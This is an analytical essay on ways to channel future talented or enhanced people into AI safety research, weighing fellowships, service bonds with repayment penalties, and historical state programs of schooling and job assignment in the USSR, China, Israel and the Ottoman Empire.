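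Safety programs are also hard to separate from company recruitment. Anthropic's fellowship trains people for safety work and supplies the company with staff. In September, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) listed separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine learning systems, both also central to capabilities work. A fellow who joins a safety team can later move to another team at the company.

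So far, few alumni seem to have gone into capabilities work. Clay estimated that about 4.5 percent of the people he looked up, around 30, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, though he judged this quickly and by eye. In a 2024 survey by MATS, three alumni chose "AI capabilities" as their work. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, and one of them described the job as both alignment and pretraining. The third worked with start-ups intended to improve safety. Alumni still close to the program tend to be the ones who reply to such surveys, so the true number may be higher.

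In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a commenter apparently from MATS gave a more recent ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, alumni in AI do more good than harm unless a capabilities researcher does more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. But the program's effect could still be bad. Suppose 80 alumni work on safety and 10 on capabilities, and without MATS the numbers would have been 75 and 3. The program would then have added five safety researchers and seven capabilities researchers.

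Another commenter argued that recruitment can help even if half the recruits end up working on capabilities. If 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, adding 500 to each lowers the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. This helps if safety research is so short of people that each new safety researcher matters much more than a new capabilities researcher. Otherwise, the recruits might only make the danger arrive sooner.

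Counting employees may also miss the worst failures. One participant in the discussion said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest people in existential risk. If the companies count as results of recruitment, it has probably done more harm than good so far. Asya replied that anyone who blames recruitment for the companies should also credit it with the movement to prevent catastrophe, and that without this movement the world would face the same risks but understand them less. Asya also said that so much money and talent now goes into AI that new recruits can hardly speed it up as the early ones may have done. That is probably true of typical recruits, but it is less clear for the exceptional people that enhancement is supposed to produce. If one of them founded a leading AI company, the harm could outweigh hundreds of ordinary successes.

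### Objections to recruiting minors

When Atlas announced its $50,000 scholarships, critics objected to giving teenagers so much money. A co-founder replied that the money was for education only. Others pointed out that students could apparently take it as a lump sum and that nobody seemed to check how they spent it. One fellow, who could have afforded college without help, defended the scholarship because it would pay for a gap year working abroad that the fellow's parents would not have funded. The gap year is a real benefit, but the example also shows how such money can give a program influence over choices that families would otherwise have made themselves. A fourteen-year-old enjoying a lavish workshop is also less likely than an adult to ask what the organizers want.

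Another concern is whether students know what a program's funders hope to achieve. SPARC teaches reasoning and mathematics, but some of its funders had a further purpose. According to a summary of its 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI and other large risks, SPARC would offer classes on choosing a career, "including AI safety research as a primary consideration". Both the institute and Open Philanthropy published their aims, but a student who applied because she liked puzzles might never have read a grant page. Matthew Clayton's objection to enrolling children in contested causes applies here too, though less strongly than it does to parents, because students choose to apply to the camp and go home after two weeks.

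Atlas's organizers said they wanted students to find important problems the staff had not thought of. According to a 2023 announcement, also titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the core classes covered subjects like careful reasoning, markets and mathematical modeling, while the risk from advanced AI was an elective alongside poverty and climate change. This is a good approach if the staff meant it and students felt free to disagree with them. But Atlas also advertised a special focus on AI that year, and students who admire their teachers can usually tell which elective the teachers care about most.

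People can feel pressure even when they have signed no contract. One commenter on Asya's article described meeting dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI regardless of their skills, experience or interests. Someone familiar with Kairos, an organization that supports student groups and runs workshops, replied that it had tried to word its decision emails so that some applicants would consider other work, without discouraging talented people who might read too much into a rejection. An enhanced teenager could feel this pressure especially strongly if a fellowship's staff knew how her parents had chosen her. Doron Blake's account of growing up as the sperm bank's prodigy is a good reason for staff not to ask applicants how they were chosen.

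Asya concedes that recruiting high school students makes less sense if powerful AI is close, because they take longer to start useful work. Another commenter replied that some start in under a year. Recruiters could approach a child born in 2027 when she is sixteen, or wait until she is at university, where far more of the people in Coefficient Giving's survey entered the field. Waiting would delay recruitment by about two years, but she would be an adult when they made their case.

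## Scholarships repaid in years of service

A fellowship leaves its graduates free to take any job. A funder who wanted more certainty could offer a service bond, a contract that pays for someone's education in return for years in a specified kind of job, with a penalty for leaving. Governments have long used such contracts to staff hospitals, schools, laboratories and ministries. If the girl born in 2027 signed one at eighteen, the funder would be the first to have an enforceable claim connected to her choice of work.

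### What the student signs

The CyberCorps Scholarship for Service, which the US government set up in 2000 to recruit cybersecurity staff, is a typical bond. The government pays universities, which award scholarships of up to three years. Oregon State University's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service* lists stipends of $27,000 a year for undergraduates and $37,000 for graduate students, on top of tuition. Under the terms in the National Science Foundation's *CyberCorps Scholarship For Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2024), graduates must start an approved job within 18 months, nearly always in government, and stay in approved work for as long as the scholarship lasted. Those who don't must repay the money, and any unpaid amount becomes a federal student loan with interest from the date of the award. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, people who leave during their first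 year of service owe the full amount, and those who leave later owe less in proportion to the time they served.

Other schemes vary these terms:

| Scheme | What it pays for | Service owed | If the person leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Service Commission scholarships, Singapore | A degree at home or abroad | Four to six years in public service | Repay, less a share for years served |
| SMART, US Department of Defense | One to five years of a science or engineering degree | One year per year funded | Repay the award |
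| National Health Service Corps scholarships, US | Up to four years of medical or other health training | One year per year funded, at least two, where clinicians are scarce | Repay three times the unserved share, with interest |
| TEACH Grants, US | Up to $4,000 a year for trainee teachers | Four years' teaching within eight, in a shortage subject at a low-income school | The grant becomes a loan, with backdated interest |
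| Talpiot, Israel | A science degree during military service | About nine years in all, including the degree | Military obligations continue |

Singapore's longest scholarship bonds are for the most expensive degrees. For example, one government scholarship listed on BrightSparks requires six years of service in return for study in an English-speaking country.

Bonds normally start near adulthood because contracts with minors are hard to enforce. In most American states and in England, someone under 18 can cancel most contracts, with a few exceptions such as those for necessities. Parents can promise to pay a penalty themselves, and Singapore's schemes have often required guarantors, but parents cannot promise their child's future labor. The Department of Defense's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program* (2025) requires applicants to be 18 by the January after the award starts.

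### When it pays to leave

Suppose a foundation spends $50,000 a year on a student's four-year degree, and she owes four years of safety work in return. If she leaves early, she must repay the $200,000, minus $50,000 for each year she has worked. Her safety job pays $140,000, the bottom of the range MATS advertised for an analyst.

Each year she stays cancels $50,000 of debt, so the job is worth $190,000 a year to her while the bond lasts. She gains by leaving only if someone else offers more than that. The threshold is the same on her first day as in her third year, because the debt and the remaining service shrink together. In general, leaving pays when

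outside salary > safety salary + *m* × *A* / *N*

where *A* is the size of the award, *N* is the number of years owed and *m* is the multiple of the award that the contract makes her repay.

| Penalty | Owed at graduation | Owed after two years | Leaving pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The award (*m* = 1) | $200,000 | $100,000 | $190,000 |
| Twice the award (*m* = 2) | $400,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 |
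| Three times the award (*m* = 3) | $600,000 | $300,000 | $290,000 |

Tax makes the bond somewhat stronger, because she has to repay the debt from after-tax pay. If she pays 35 percent tax on the extra salary, she needs about $77,000 more pay to cover each $50,000 of debt, and the first threshold rises to about $217,000. These are still ordinary salaries at AI companies, and Anthropic pays even its fellows at about that rate.

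A rival employer could also pay her debt. If an AI company expected her to stay four years and be worth $100,000 a year more than it paid her, it could spend up to $400,000 on hiring her. That would cover the ordinary penalty if she left on the day she graduated, or the triple penalty if she left after at least sixteen months of service. A company that offers signing bonuses in the millions could pay any of these sums.

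So a bond mostly keeps people whose other offers are only slightly better. It is least effective at keeping the exceptional researchers on whom hopes for enhancement depend. A much larger penalty might keep them, but the most able students can usually pay for university another way, so they would have good reason not to sign.

### Who finishes and who leaves

Most people who start working under a bond complete it. *Outcome Evaluation of SMART Program 2.0* (Belanich, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) counted 1,921 scholars who should have finished their service by 2022, and 96 percent had. That figure leaves out students who never reached the job. For the whole program, DVIDS's *SMART Scholarship-for-Service Program Builds the DoD STEM Workforce* gives a success rate of 91 percent.

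Singapore's record is similar. Ministries and statutory boards awarded about 450 scholarships a year between 2014 and 2023, according to the Public Service Division's *Termination of scholarship bonds by Government scholarship recipients* (2025). Each year about ten people broke their bonds while studying and 14 while working. If those numbers are steady, roughly 5 percent of each intake leaves early. Among teachers, the share is about 1.5 percent of annual recruitment, according to the Ministry of Education's *Reasons for teachers breaking their bonds* (2022). Money may not be the only reason so few leave. In the 1990s, Singapore's Economic Development Board publicly named scholars who had broken their bonds, which could hurt a career in a small country.

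The people most likely to leave SMART resemble those a funder would want to bond to AI safety work, who might well be computer scientists with doctorates and long commitments. Belanich and colleagues found that about 7.5 percent of computer scientists left during their service, while no civil engineers did. People with doctorates left more often than those with lower degrees, and people with longer commitments generally left more often than those with shorter ones. The records rarely included reasons, but the evaluators pointed to the much larger salaries that computer scientists can earn in private companies.

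TEACH Grants have done far worse. In 2018 the American Institutes for Research reported that 63 percent of recipients who began their service period before July 2014 had their grants converted to loans by mid-2016. Some never taught in a qualifying school, but others did the required teaching and missed a yearly paperwork deadline. An earlier federal audit had found that the government or its contractor converted more than 2,000 grants by mistake. The Department of Education later restored grants to thousands of teachers. Most recipients had expected to meet the conditions when they signed, so informed consent did little to protect them.

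### After the bond ends

A bond covers only a few years of a career that can last forty. The two SMART evaluations reach different conclusions about whether scholars stay after that. Balakrishnan, Acheson-Field and colleagues (2018), in *Science, Mathematics & Research for Transformation (SMART) Outcome Evaluation Report*, found that 55 percent of newly recruited scholars were still with the Defense Department at five years, compared with 78 percent of similar staff hired in other ways. The scholars' starting salaries were $4,756 lower on average, perhaps because the bond made it hard for them to bargain with rival offers. Of those who left, 45 percent went to private companies outside defense, and only about 12 percent went to contractors or research centers that serve the department.

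Belanich and colleagues found that 72 percent of the scholars who had completed their service were still with the department, and that scholars were about as likely as other staff to stay, or slightly more likely. The department had been trying to raise scholars' starting pay in the meantime. But the 72 percent includes people who had only just become free to leave, so it is weaker evidence about lasting careers than the five-year figure.

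CyberCorps data don't reliably show whether graduates stay in government after their required service. *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), a Government Accountability Office audit, found that the program relied on surveys that only 32 to 50 percent of graduates answered. In the 2023 survey, 31 percent of those who had finished their service one to eight years earlier were still in their first position, though many of the others may have moved to another government job.

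Doctors have been followed for longer. Donald Pathman and colleagues reported in 1992 that after about nine years, 12 percent of the National Health Service Corps doctors they followed were still in the same rural practice, compared with 39 percent of other rural doctors. A 2012 federal report found that 55 percent of the Corps's clinicians were still working in underserved areas ten years after their service, but it used a looser test, because it counted moving from one underserved area to another as staying.

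Israel's Talpiot program shows that a state can benefit from a bond even if people later leave. The Israeli military founded it in 1979, after the Yom Kippur War exposed weaknesses in its technology. Each year the program takes a few dozen of the country's most gifted school leavers. They study physics, mathematics and computing at the Hebrew University, then spend about six years mainly on military research and development. Many later start or join technology companies, including Marius Nacht, who co-founded the security company Check Point. The military has published little about how many recruits finish or stay. It also has an advantage that no foundation could copy. Most young Israelis must serve anyway, so for part of the bond a recruit gives up ordinary conscription rather than a well-paid job.

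### When the employer has no job to give

By October 2023, CyberCorps had placed 94 percent of its graduates in approved jobs. In 2025 the Trump administration froze federal hiring, and agencies including NASA withdrew offers. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) describes a student at Indiana University who already owed more than $100,000 and faced another $150,000 in debt. A student in New Jersey, who had left a ten-year corporate career to join the program, said, "The terms of the agreement changed." About 250 scholars organized to ask for relief. Officials advised them to "get creative" in their job search and reminded them that jobs with government contractors did not count.

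That November, Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue 'mass deferment' of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) reported that the Office of Personnel Management planned to extend graduates' deadlines. The office told MeriTalk that it had not yet moved anyone into repayment. Some students then lost a second year of placements when the federal cybersecurity agency canceled its summer internships, according to CyberMaterial's *CISA cancels CyberCorps summer internships*.

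The students had done what they agreed to do, but the contract put most of the risk of a hiring freeze on them. The law lets the government waive a debt for extreme hardship, but the government released only 12 people from their obligations between 2014 and 2023.

### A grant that can become a debt

A funder can pay a student's tuition and demand the money back if she leaves the approved work early, or it can have her borrow the money and repay the loan for her while she does that work. If the sums match, someone who cared only about money would value the two offers equally.

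New York University's law school tested this by assigning the two packages to admitted students by lottery. Both rewarded public-interest law, which pays much less than corporate practice. Erica Field found in *Educational debt burden and career choice* (2009) that students whose tuition the school paid were about a third more likely to take a public-interest job after graduating than those with the loan. When students learned the lottery results before deciding whether to enroll, the tuition group was also about twice as likely to enroll. Field attributes the difference to a dislike of debt.

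If the result carried over to safety work, and 30 of every 100 graduates with the loan took safety jobs, about 40 of every 100 with the grant would, at no extra cost. That is a large effect for a change of wording and timing. But the result comes from one law school, and law students choosing a first job may not behave like researchers whom AI companies are trying to hire.

Field's result supports paying tuition up front. But TEACH Grants also pay up front, and many teachers learned of the debt only after they owed it. A fair program would tell the student every year exactly what she would owe if she left, and would not convert her grant to a loan because she missed a form.

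The debt may also push people who leave safety research toward capabilities work. Rothstein and Rouse, in *Constrained After College*, studied a selective university that replaced loans with grants, and found that debt led graduates to choose substantially better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public-interest work. Someone who gave up on safety research might otherwise have gone into medicine or teaching, but with $200,000 to repay, she would have a strong reason to choose capabilities work. A safety bond could avoid this by charging the penalty only to people who take capabilities jobs.

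### Who decides what counts as safety work

Someone must certify that a job satisfies the bond. This has been difficult even for CyberCorps, where the question is usually whether a cybersecurity job is in government. Some professors who run the program on campuses told GAO that the law's categories of agency were unclear. By October 2021, about a quarter of placements had been at national laboratories or federally funded research centers, and GAO was still examining whether the law allowed jobs at those research centers. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, campus heads wanted the government to judge the program by more than whether every graduate entered federal service.

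Safety work would be much harder to define. A foundation could publish a list of approved employers. Leaving out the large AI companies would exclude many of the best-equipped safety teams, but including them would let the student serve her bond by making their models more powerful. Approving particular jobs would be more precise, but companies write their own job descriptions, and people change teams. GAO found that CyberCorps checked employment only at the start and end of service, so a similar check could miss someone who moved to a capabilities team in her second year.

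The foundation might instead ask a panel of experts to review each person's work annually, but most of those experts would work for the companies, competing safety groups or the funder. Companies would also keep much of the relevant research secret. A strict panel would put honest researchers into debt over borderline cases, as happened to teachers, while a lenient one would pay for capabilities work.

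A supporter could answer that the panel does not have to be right about every job. It could approve clear cases in advance, let people appeal, and give them the benefit of the doubt if they asked permission before accepting a post. This would resolve most honest disputes but would do little about an employer that disguised the work.

Even an honest panel could not always tell where research would lead. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems from human judgements, which several of them saw as a step toward safety. Companies later used versions of it to turn language models into popular chatbots. People in the field still argue about whether the method did more to make AI safe or to speed up its development.

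Supporters can reasonably reply that safety work can be worth funding even if it also advances capabilities. Suppose a safety researcher's results help capabilities half as much as a full-time capabilities researcher's would. She still does more good than harm if the capabilities researcher does less than twice as much harm as her safety work does good. The panel could also ask her to withhold results that mainly improve performance. Both she and the panel would still be guessing at the size of the good and the harm.

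### Ten years is a long time in AI

If the girl signed in 2045, studied for four years and owed six years of work, the contract would run until 2055. A ten-year contract signed in 2016 would have predated the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Much of the field had changed by 2020, when the student would have graduated, and by 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research, so a list of approved jobs from 2016 would no longer have made sense.

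The funder could update the list each year and cancel the debt if no suitable job existed. It would then bear more of the risk, which seems right, since a foundation can survive a bad year more easily than a graduate. But being able to change the list also gives the funder power over the researcher. She might conclude after three years that the approved research was useless, or that campaigning for a halt would do more good. If the funder disagreed, she would have to pay $150,000 to act on her own judgement, assuming the simple penalty and the same $50,000 a year. The researchers who came to understand the problem best might be among the first to want to change direction.

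There is little evidence on whether people under a bond do original work. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared SMART scholars who had doctorates with other defense scientists, and found no difference in how often other researchers cited their papers. Half of the managers they interviewed rated scholars above comparable staff, and the other half rated them equal. Talpiot's graduates have a reputation for inventive engineering. These results are evidence against the idea that a bond makes people less original, but these programs choose unusually able students, and citations are a poor measure of whether someone will have the rare kind of idea that alignment may need. A bond that required people to stay in the field but let them choose their employer and topic would probably do less damage than one that tied them to a single laboratory.

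### How many careers a bond might change

Suppose a foundation offers the four-year bond to students who will later become the 50 enhanced AI researchers imagined earlier, 15 of whom would choose safety work anyway. Twelve of those 15 accept because they lose little by doing so, and eight of the other 35 also accept. The foundation pays $200,000 for each of the 20, or $4 million. If, as in SMART, 96 percent of the eight finish their service and 55 percent of those stay on, about four of the 50 change careers for good. Each lasting change costs about $1 million, compared with $400,000 in the middle case for a MATS-style fellowship, though the bond also produces about 30 years of safety work from the eight during their service. The result depends mostly on how many of the 35 sign, which nobody knows. In SMART, 30 percent of the new recruits surveyed had not known about science jobs at the department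 before they applied, so a bond can bring in some people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

The foundation could improve these odds by waiting to sign people up until they have finished training or nearly finished. By then they know the work and what else they could earn, so they make fewer promises they later regret. Pathman and colleagues found in 2004 that about nine in ten doctors completed their service in state programs that signed them up at that stage, mostly in exchange for paying off their loans, compared with about two thirds in programs that gave scholarships to students.

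A foundation that followed this approach could offer graduates $50,000 toward their student loans for each year of safety work. A rival would still have to offer a graduate more than $190,000 to make her better off, as under the simple bond, but if she changed her mind she would lose only future payments. Field's result suggests that having to borrow first would put some students off. For graduates without debts, the foundation could add the $50,000 to their salaries, which would give them the same reason to stay without any penalty for leaving.

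## Specialised state schools and assigned jobs

A foundation has to wait for someone to accept its offer, but a government has many other tools. Suppose the girl's country decides in 2042, when she is fifteen, that it needs more AI researchers. It can test children her age, send the best to a boarding school, set the number of university places in each subject, assign her a job when she graduates, and stop her from moving abroad. Singapore's scholarships and Israel's Talpiot program use some of these tools on people who have applied. The Soviet Union and China were allocators in the full sense, because they used versions of all of them on a whole generation of graduates.

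A state program can teach people well and still lose them, so it helps to look separately at whether they became skilled, whether they entered the intended field, and whether they stayed once they were free to leave.

### The Soviet mathematics schools

In 1963 the Soviet government founded four boarding schools for mathematics and physics, in Moscow, Leningrad, Kiev and Novosibirsk, according to Russkiy Mir's *Proud of Our People! Andrey Kolmogorov*. Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, led the effort in Moscow, and Mikhail Lavrentyev, who had founded a research city outside Novosibirsk, led it in Siberia. The Siberian school found candidates through science competitions, invited the best to a summer school, and chose its pupils from those who attended.

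Pupils arrived at fifteen or sixteen and lived together. Two of the Moscow school's staff write in the EMS Newsletter (2016) that university researchers taught many of the courses, chose much of the content and supervised pupils' own projects.

The schools also had unusual freedom. *Specialized Schools for Mathematics as a Mirror of Change in Russia* (Karp, 2005) describes principals who did not belong to the Communist Party and a teacher who had spent years in a labor camp. Pupils worked out results that children at other schools memorized. Karp thinks the state favored physicists and mathematicians because they were building its nuclear weapons and their work raised fewer ideological problems than poetry did.

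Some of the schools' pupils became exceptional mathematicians. Yuri Matiyasevich, who spent his last school year at Kolmogorov's school, completed the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem at 22. But he had already attended a special mathematics school in Leningrad, and it is hard to know how much a school adds when it picks children like him. In 2014, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu, Joshua Angrist and Parag Pathak reported that selective public schools in Boston and New York did little to raise test scores. They compared pupils who had narrowly won a place with pupils who had narrowly missed one. Kolmogorov's school may well have added more, because its pupils were learning to do research from professional researchers.

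The schools were very good at producing people for the intended field. Karp reports that by 2005 their graduates made up over 90 percent of the mathematics department at St. Petersburg State University.

The schools also produced people who questioned authority. In the 1970s, officials found what the mathematician Sergei Novikov called "a spirit of dissent" among the pupils and began suppressing it. A former teacher at Kolmogorov's school recalled that admissions began to give more weight to social background and less to aptitude. Lessons became practice for university entrance exams. When the government wanted more such schools in 1988, it could increase the number quickly, but too few teachers could teach in the old way. A state that wanted original safety researchers might face similar dissent, since pupils who learn to question proofs will probably also question the state's plans for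 AI.

The state was only partly responsible for the success of Soviet mathematics. Gerovitch (2013) argues in *Parallel Worlds* that the field thrived because mathematicians built their own network of study circles, open seminars and free courses. They needed it because the authorities restricted travel, kept much research secret and discriminated in university admissions, above all against Jews. This discrimination kept some gifted children out of the best universities even as the government was founding schools for such children.

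### How the state assigned jobs

Soviet planners assigned jobs to full-time graduates of universities and technical colleges from the early 1930s. Grossman (1977), in *The National Politics of Labor Policy*, describes the procedure used after 1968. Moscow approved a national plan that listed which enterprises needed each institution's graduates. At least four months before graduation, a commission matched students to those jobs. The head of the institution chaired the commission, with a ministry official as deputy and members from the Communist Party and its youth league.

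The graduate then owed three years' work. Managers could hire a recent graduate only if she had papers assigning her to them or allowing her to look for work herself. In 1975 about 15 percent of those subject to placement were allowed to look for their own work. Evening and correspondence students were exempt from placement, and as their numbers grew, the share of graduates the state could assign fell from 83 percent in 1955 to 63 percent in 1975.

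Few people refused openly. Gateway to Russia's *How Soviet people got a job* reports that 130 of more than 7,000 Leningrad graduates (under 2 percent) turned down their postings in 1959. Refusal was risky because failing to turn up was a crime for a long time, and in the early 1960s graduates did not receive their diplomas until they had worked for several years. Some got around the rules by marrying, because the state tried to place couples in the same area. One youth-league official in Leningrad indignantly suggested that some students would marry the statue of Peter the Great to escape a posting. The 130 refusals do not include these people or anyone who accepted a job and never arrived.

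Even people who turned up did not always do the work they had trained for. Granick (1979), in *Labor Markets in the USSR*, estimated that about a third of the technical-college graduates working in industry in 1975 had manual jobs. The USSR had trained more technicians than its economy could use. After their three years, graduates could generally leave on two weeks' notice, like most other Soviet workers.

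Belarus still assigns jobs to graduates. A critical report by the youth organization Moladzbel, *They don't ask you. They assign you* (2026), counts 98,000 graduates assigned in 2024, about three quarters of them to the state sector. They owe one to five years of work, and those who refuse must pay six to twelve months' salary. In the Brest region, 42.5 percent did not keep their first assigned job. Keeping more than half is a fairly good result for the government, although most of these graduates did not have the option of working for an AI company.

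### What people did after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, its mathematicians became free to leave the country or the profession. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012) uses publication records to trace 12,224 of them. About 1,051 (9 percent) emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

The losses were much worse than one would guess from the 9 percent figure, because those who left for America were among the best. Before 1992 they had published ten more papers each, on average, than those who stayed, and other mathematicians had cited them far more often. After arriving, they also published more than the average American mathematician. Plans for safety research that rely on a few exceptional people would be especially vulnerable to such losses.

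The state had lost the émigrés in this count, but most were still doing mathematics, since Borjas and Doran could identify an émigré only if he or she published after 1992. Other people left the field without leaving the country. A column in The Moscow Times (2012) argues that the Soviet system had channeled talent into mathematics and physics by making business, politics, the social sciences and much of the arts hard or impossible to enter. Once those careers opened up, many students and graduates chose them.

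The change was slower for ordinary graduates. *The transition from school to work in Russia during and after socialism* (Bühler and Konietzka, 2008) used a survey of 6,455 Russians to compare people who started work before and after 1991. Unemployment after graduation became more common, and more people began in low-status jobs, but particular degrees still tended to lead to the same occupations as before. People with a specialized education have good reason to use it even when nobody requires them to.

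Small grants also helped keep people in science. In 1993 and 1994, a foundation set up by George Soros gave $500 each to more than 28,000 scientists from the former Soviet Union who had published enough to qualify. Ina Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the cutoff and found that, for those near it, the grants more than doubled publications and made them more likely to stay in science. Salaries were collapsing at the time, so $500 was a lot of money. A payment that size would not have a similar effect on someone choosing between AI employers in 2049.

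The American side of the story shows the risk when a field gains people faster than jobs. Borjas and Doran found that Americans who worked on the same topics as the émigrés published less after they arrived, and that many moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for this loss, but there was little sign that total output grew much. If safety research had a fixed number of posts, assigning 50 enhanced people to it would mostly push out others, and the world would gain only the difference in quality between the two groups' work.

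Soviet controls also distorted which problems people worked on. Between 1984 and 1989, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. One mathematician told Borjas and Doran that statistics was politically dangerous because it meant handling sensitive data. In AI, it might be politically dangerous to look for evidence that the government's own systems are unsafe.

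### The American response to Sputnik

In 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, the US Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorized roughly $1 billion over four years. It paid for student loans, graduate fellowships, laboratory equipment in schools, language teaching, and tests and counselors to identify able teenagers. The act did not require recipients to work on defense. Borrowers who became schoolteachers could have up to half of their loan canceled, and the act gave preference for fellowships to people who wanted to teach at universities.

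American universities awarded about 9,000 doctorates in 1958 and nearly 30,000 in 1970. The share of public high school students taking a modern foreign language rose from about 16 percent to 28 percent between 1958 and 1968, then fell again in the 1970s. The act probably contributed to both increases, but so did the growth of universities and other federal research money. Some students also pursued doctorates to avoid the draft. Students in many subjects could get the act's money, so the totals are weak evidence of how many people the act steered into science who would otherwise have done something else.

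The government was less reliable about jobs. Around 1970 it cut spending on research, and physicists struggled to find work. The historian David Kaiser found that 1,053 people registered with the American Physical Society's placement service in 1971, when employers were advertising 53 jobs there. Many left physics, though they had been willing to stay. Young people who enter safety research because a government is paying for it take a similar risk, since the government might lose interest after ten years even if the danger from AI lasts for fifty.

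Other countries have copied the Soviet schools without the job assignments. In 2012, TES's *From Russia, with Gove* described a British plan to base new mathematics schools partly on Kolmogorov's. Pupils at the first of these schools, which opened in 2014, can choose any university or career.

### China's gifted classes

China began assigning jobs to university graduates in the 1950s. The state also controlled where they lived, because people needed local registration papers to get housing and rationed food. The government loosened the system from the mid-1980s and had largely abandoned it by 2000, but during that period it still tried to keep graduates in the country. From 1990, graduates who wanted to study abroad at their own expense first had to work in China for several years. Later, they could repay the state for their education instead.

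The University of Science and Technology of China opened a special class for gifted children in 1978. It took 21 students at first, some as young as eleven. The best known was Ning Bo, who entered at thirteen. By most accounts he wanted to study astronomy at another university, but the school would not let him go and kept him in physics, which he disliked. He became a lecturer at nineteen and a Buddhist monk in his late thirties.

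Many of his successors have had brilliant careers, including Xiaowei Zhuang, a Harvard biophysicist. But the university has reported that only around a fifth of the class's early graduates went into academic research, while most went into business, finance and technology. The class was meant to train scientists, so it was more successful at developing students' skills than at steering them into scientific careers.

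In 2020 the Ministry of Education started the Strong Base Plan, which admits about 6,000 students a year to leading universities in subjects such as mathematics, physics, chemistry, history and philosophy. Students generally cannot transfer to a degree outside the plan, and many can continue straight to a doctorate. The plan therefore controls what students study more tightly than what they do afterwards. The first group finished their undergraduate degrees in 2024. Most of those who went on to a doctorate are still studying, so it will be years before anyone knows how many stay in basic science.

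More recent classes have supplied AI companies directly. In 2005 the computer scientist Andrew Yao founded an elite class at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its graduates started Megvii, a face-recognition company. Another graduate, Shunyu Yao, worked at OpenAI before becoming chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that former pupils of China's "genius classes" held leading positions throughout the country's AI industry. The companies attracted them with interesting problems and high pay, much as their American rivals do, so nobody had to assign them there.

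Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have both repeatedly warned about extreme risks from AI. Zhang joined the gifted class at the University of Science and Technology of China at twelve and later became president of Baidu, a large AI company. Their examples suggest that a program meant to strengthen an industry can also produce people who worry about its risks. But Zhang spoke up late in his career, and Yao's warnings did not stop his students from building AI companies.

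China has had some success in keeping this talent. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution looked up more than 200 researchers who had written papers for the AI company DeepSeek and found that over half had only ever studied and worked in China. The authorities do not rely only on researchers' willingness to stay. That year, news organizations reported that officials had told leading AI researchers to avoid traveling to the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had given up their passports.

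### The Ottoman levy

The most coercive state program of this kind began in the fourteenth century and lasted about three hundred years. Ottoman officials took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, and made them convert to Islam. Most became Janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry. The most promising went to palace schools and could rise to govern the empire. Sokollu Mehmed, who was taken from a village in Bosnia, was grand vizier from 1565 to 1579. Some families married off their sons very young because officials did not take married boys.

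By the state's own standards, the levy worked for a long time. The boys learned the skills, did the jobs and were not free to leave. But the levy had also created a capable, close-knit group whose interests sometimes differed from the sultans'. The Janissaries won the right to marry and to bring their sons into the corps. In 1622 they overthrew Sultan Osman II, who had planned to replace them, and his captors killed him. The corps survived until 1826, when another sultan destroyed it with artillery. A government that collected its most intelligent children and trained them together for a single purpose would have to consider that they might one day take control of the project.

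### Would a state choose safety work?

A state's power to assign jobs helps AI safety only if the state uses it for that purpose. Suppose a government can assign all 50 of the enhanced AI researchers imagined earlier, 15 of whom would choose safety work anyway. If it assigns them all to safety work or all to other work, safety gets either 50 people or none. The expected number is higher than 15 only if the chance that the government picks safety is above 30 percent.

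Some people would leave when their term ended. If 57.5 percent stayed in work they would not have chosen, as in Brest, a government that picked safety would end up with about 35 safety researchers, and one that picked capabilities would end up with about six. If a capabilities researcher does three times as much harm as a safety researcher does good, the group would need 38 safety researchers to do more good than harm, so even 35 would be too few.

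Military rivalry was a major reason for the Soviet schools, the American act and Talpiot, and the Strong Base Plan is meant to serve China's strategic needs. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that a regime willing to force people to use enhancement might also force them to do AI research. Forced research seems quite likely under a government that already coerces enhancement and treats AI as a matter of national survival. Benson-Tilsen adds that a country might speed up its work on AI if it saw a rival enhancing people and not sharing the technology. So a program intended to produce safety researchers could intensify the AI race about twenty years before any of them started work.

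A simple model shows why even a government that believed in the danger might choose capabilities. Suppose a capabilities researcher gives the country an advantage over its rivals worth *g*, does harm *h* to the world, and could have done good *b* in safety work instead. If the government counts only the share *s* of the good and harm that falls on its own people, it prefers capabilities work when

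*g* > *s*(*b* + *h*)

If *b*, *h* and *g* all equal 1 and the country has a fifth of the world's people, the government gains 1 and counts a loss of only 0.4, while the world loses 2. An international halt adds a penalty for cheating, assumed in the table to be 2 if other countries detect the work.

| Situation | Advantage | Expected penalty | Loss the government counts | Net gain from capabilities work |
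|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Halt, half of cheating detected | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Halt, a tenth of cheating detected | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.4 |

With these numbers, a halt makes safety work the better choice if other countries catch more than 30% of cheats. They could probably catch that many in the giant training runs of Red research, but much less easily in Blue research, where enhanced people might contribute most.

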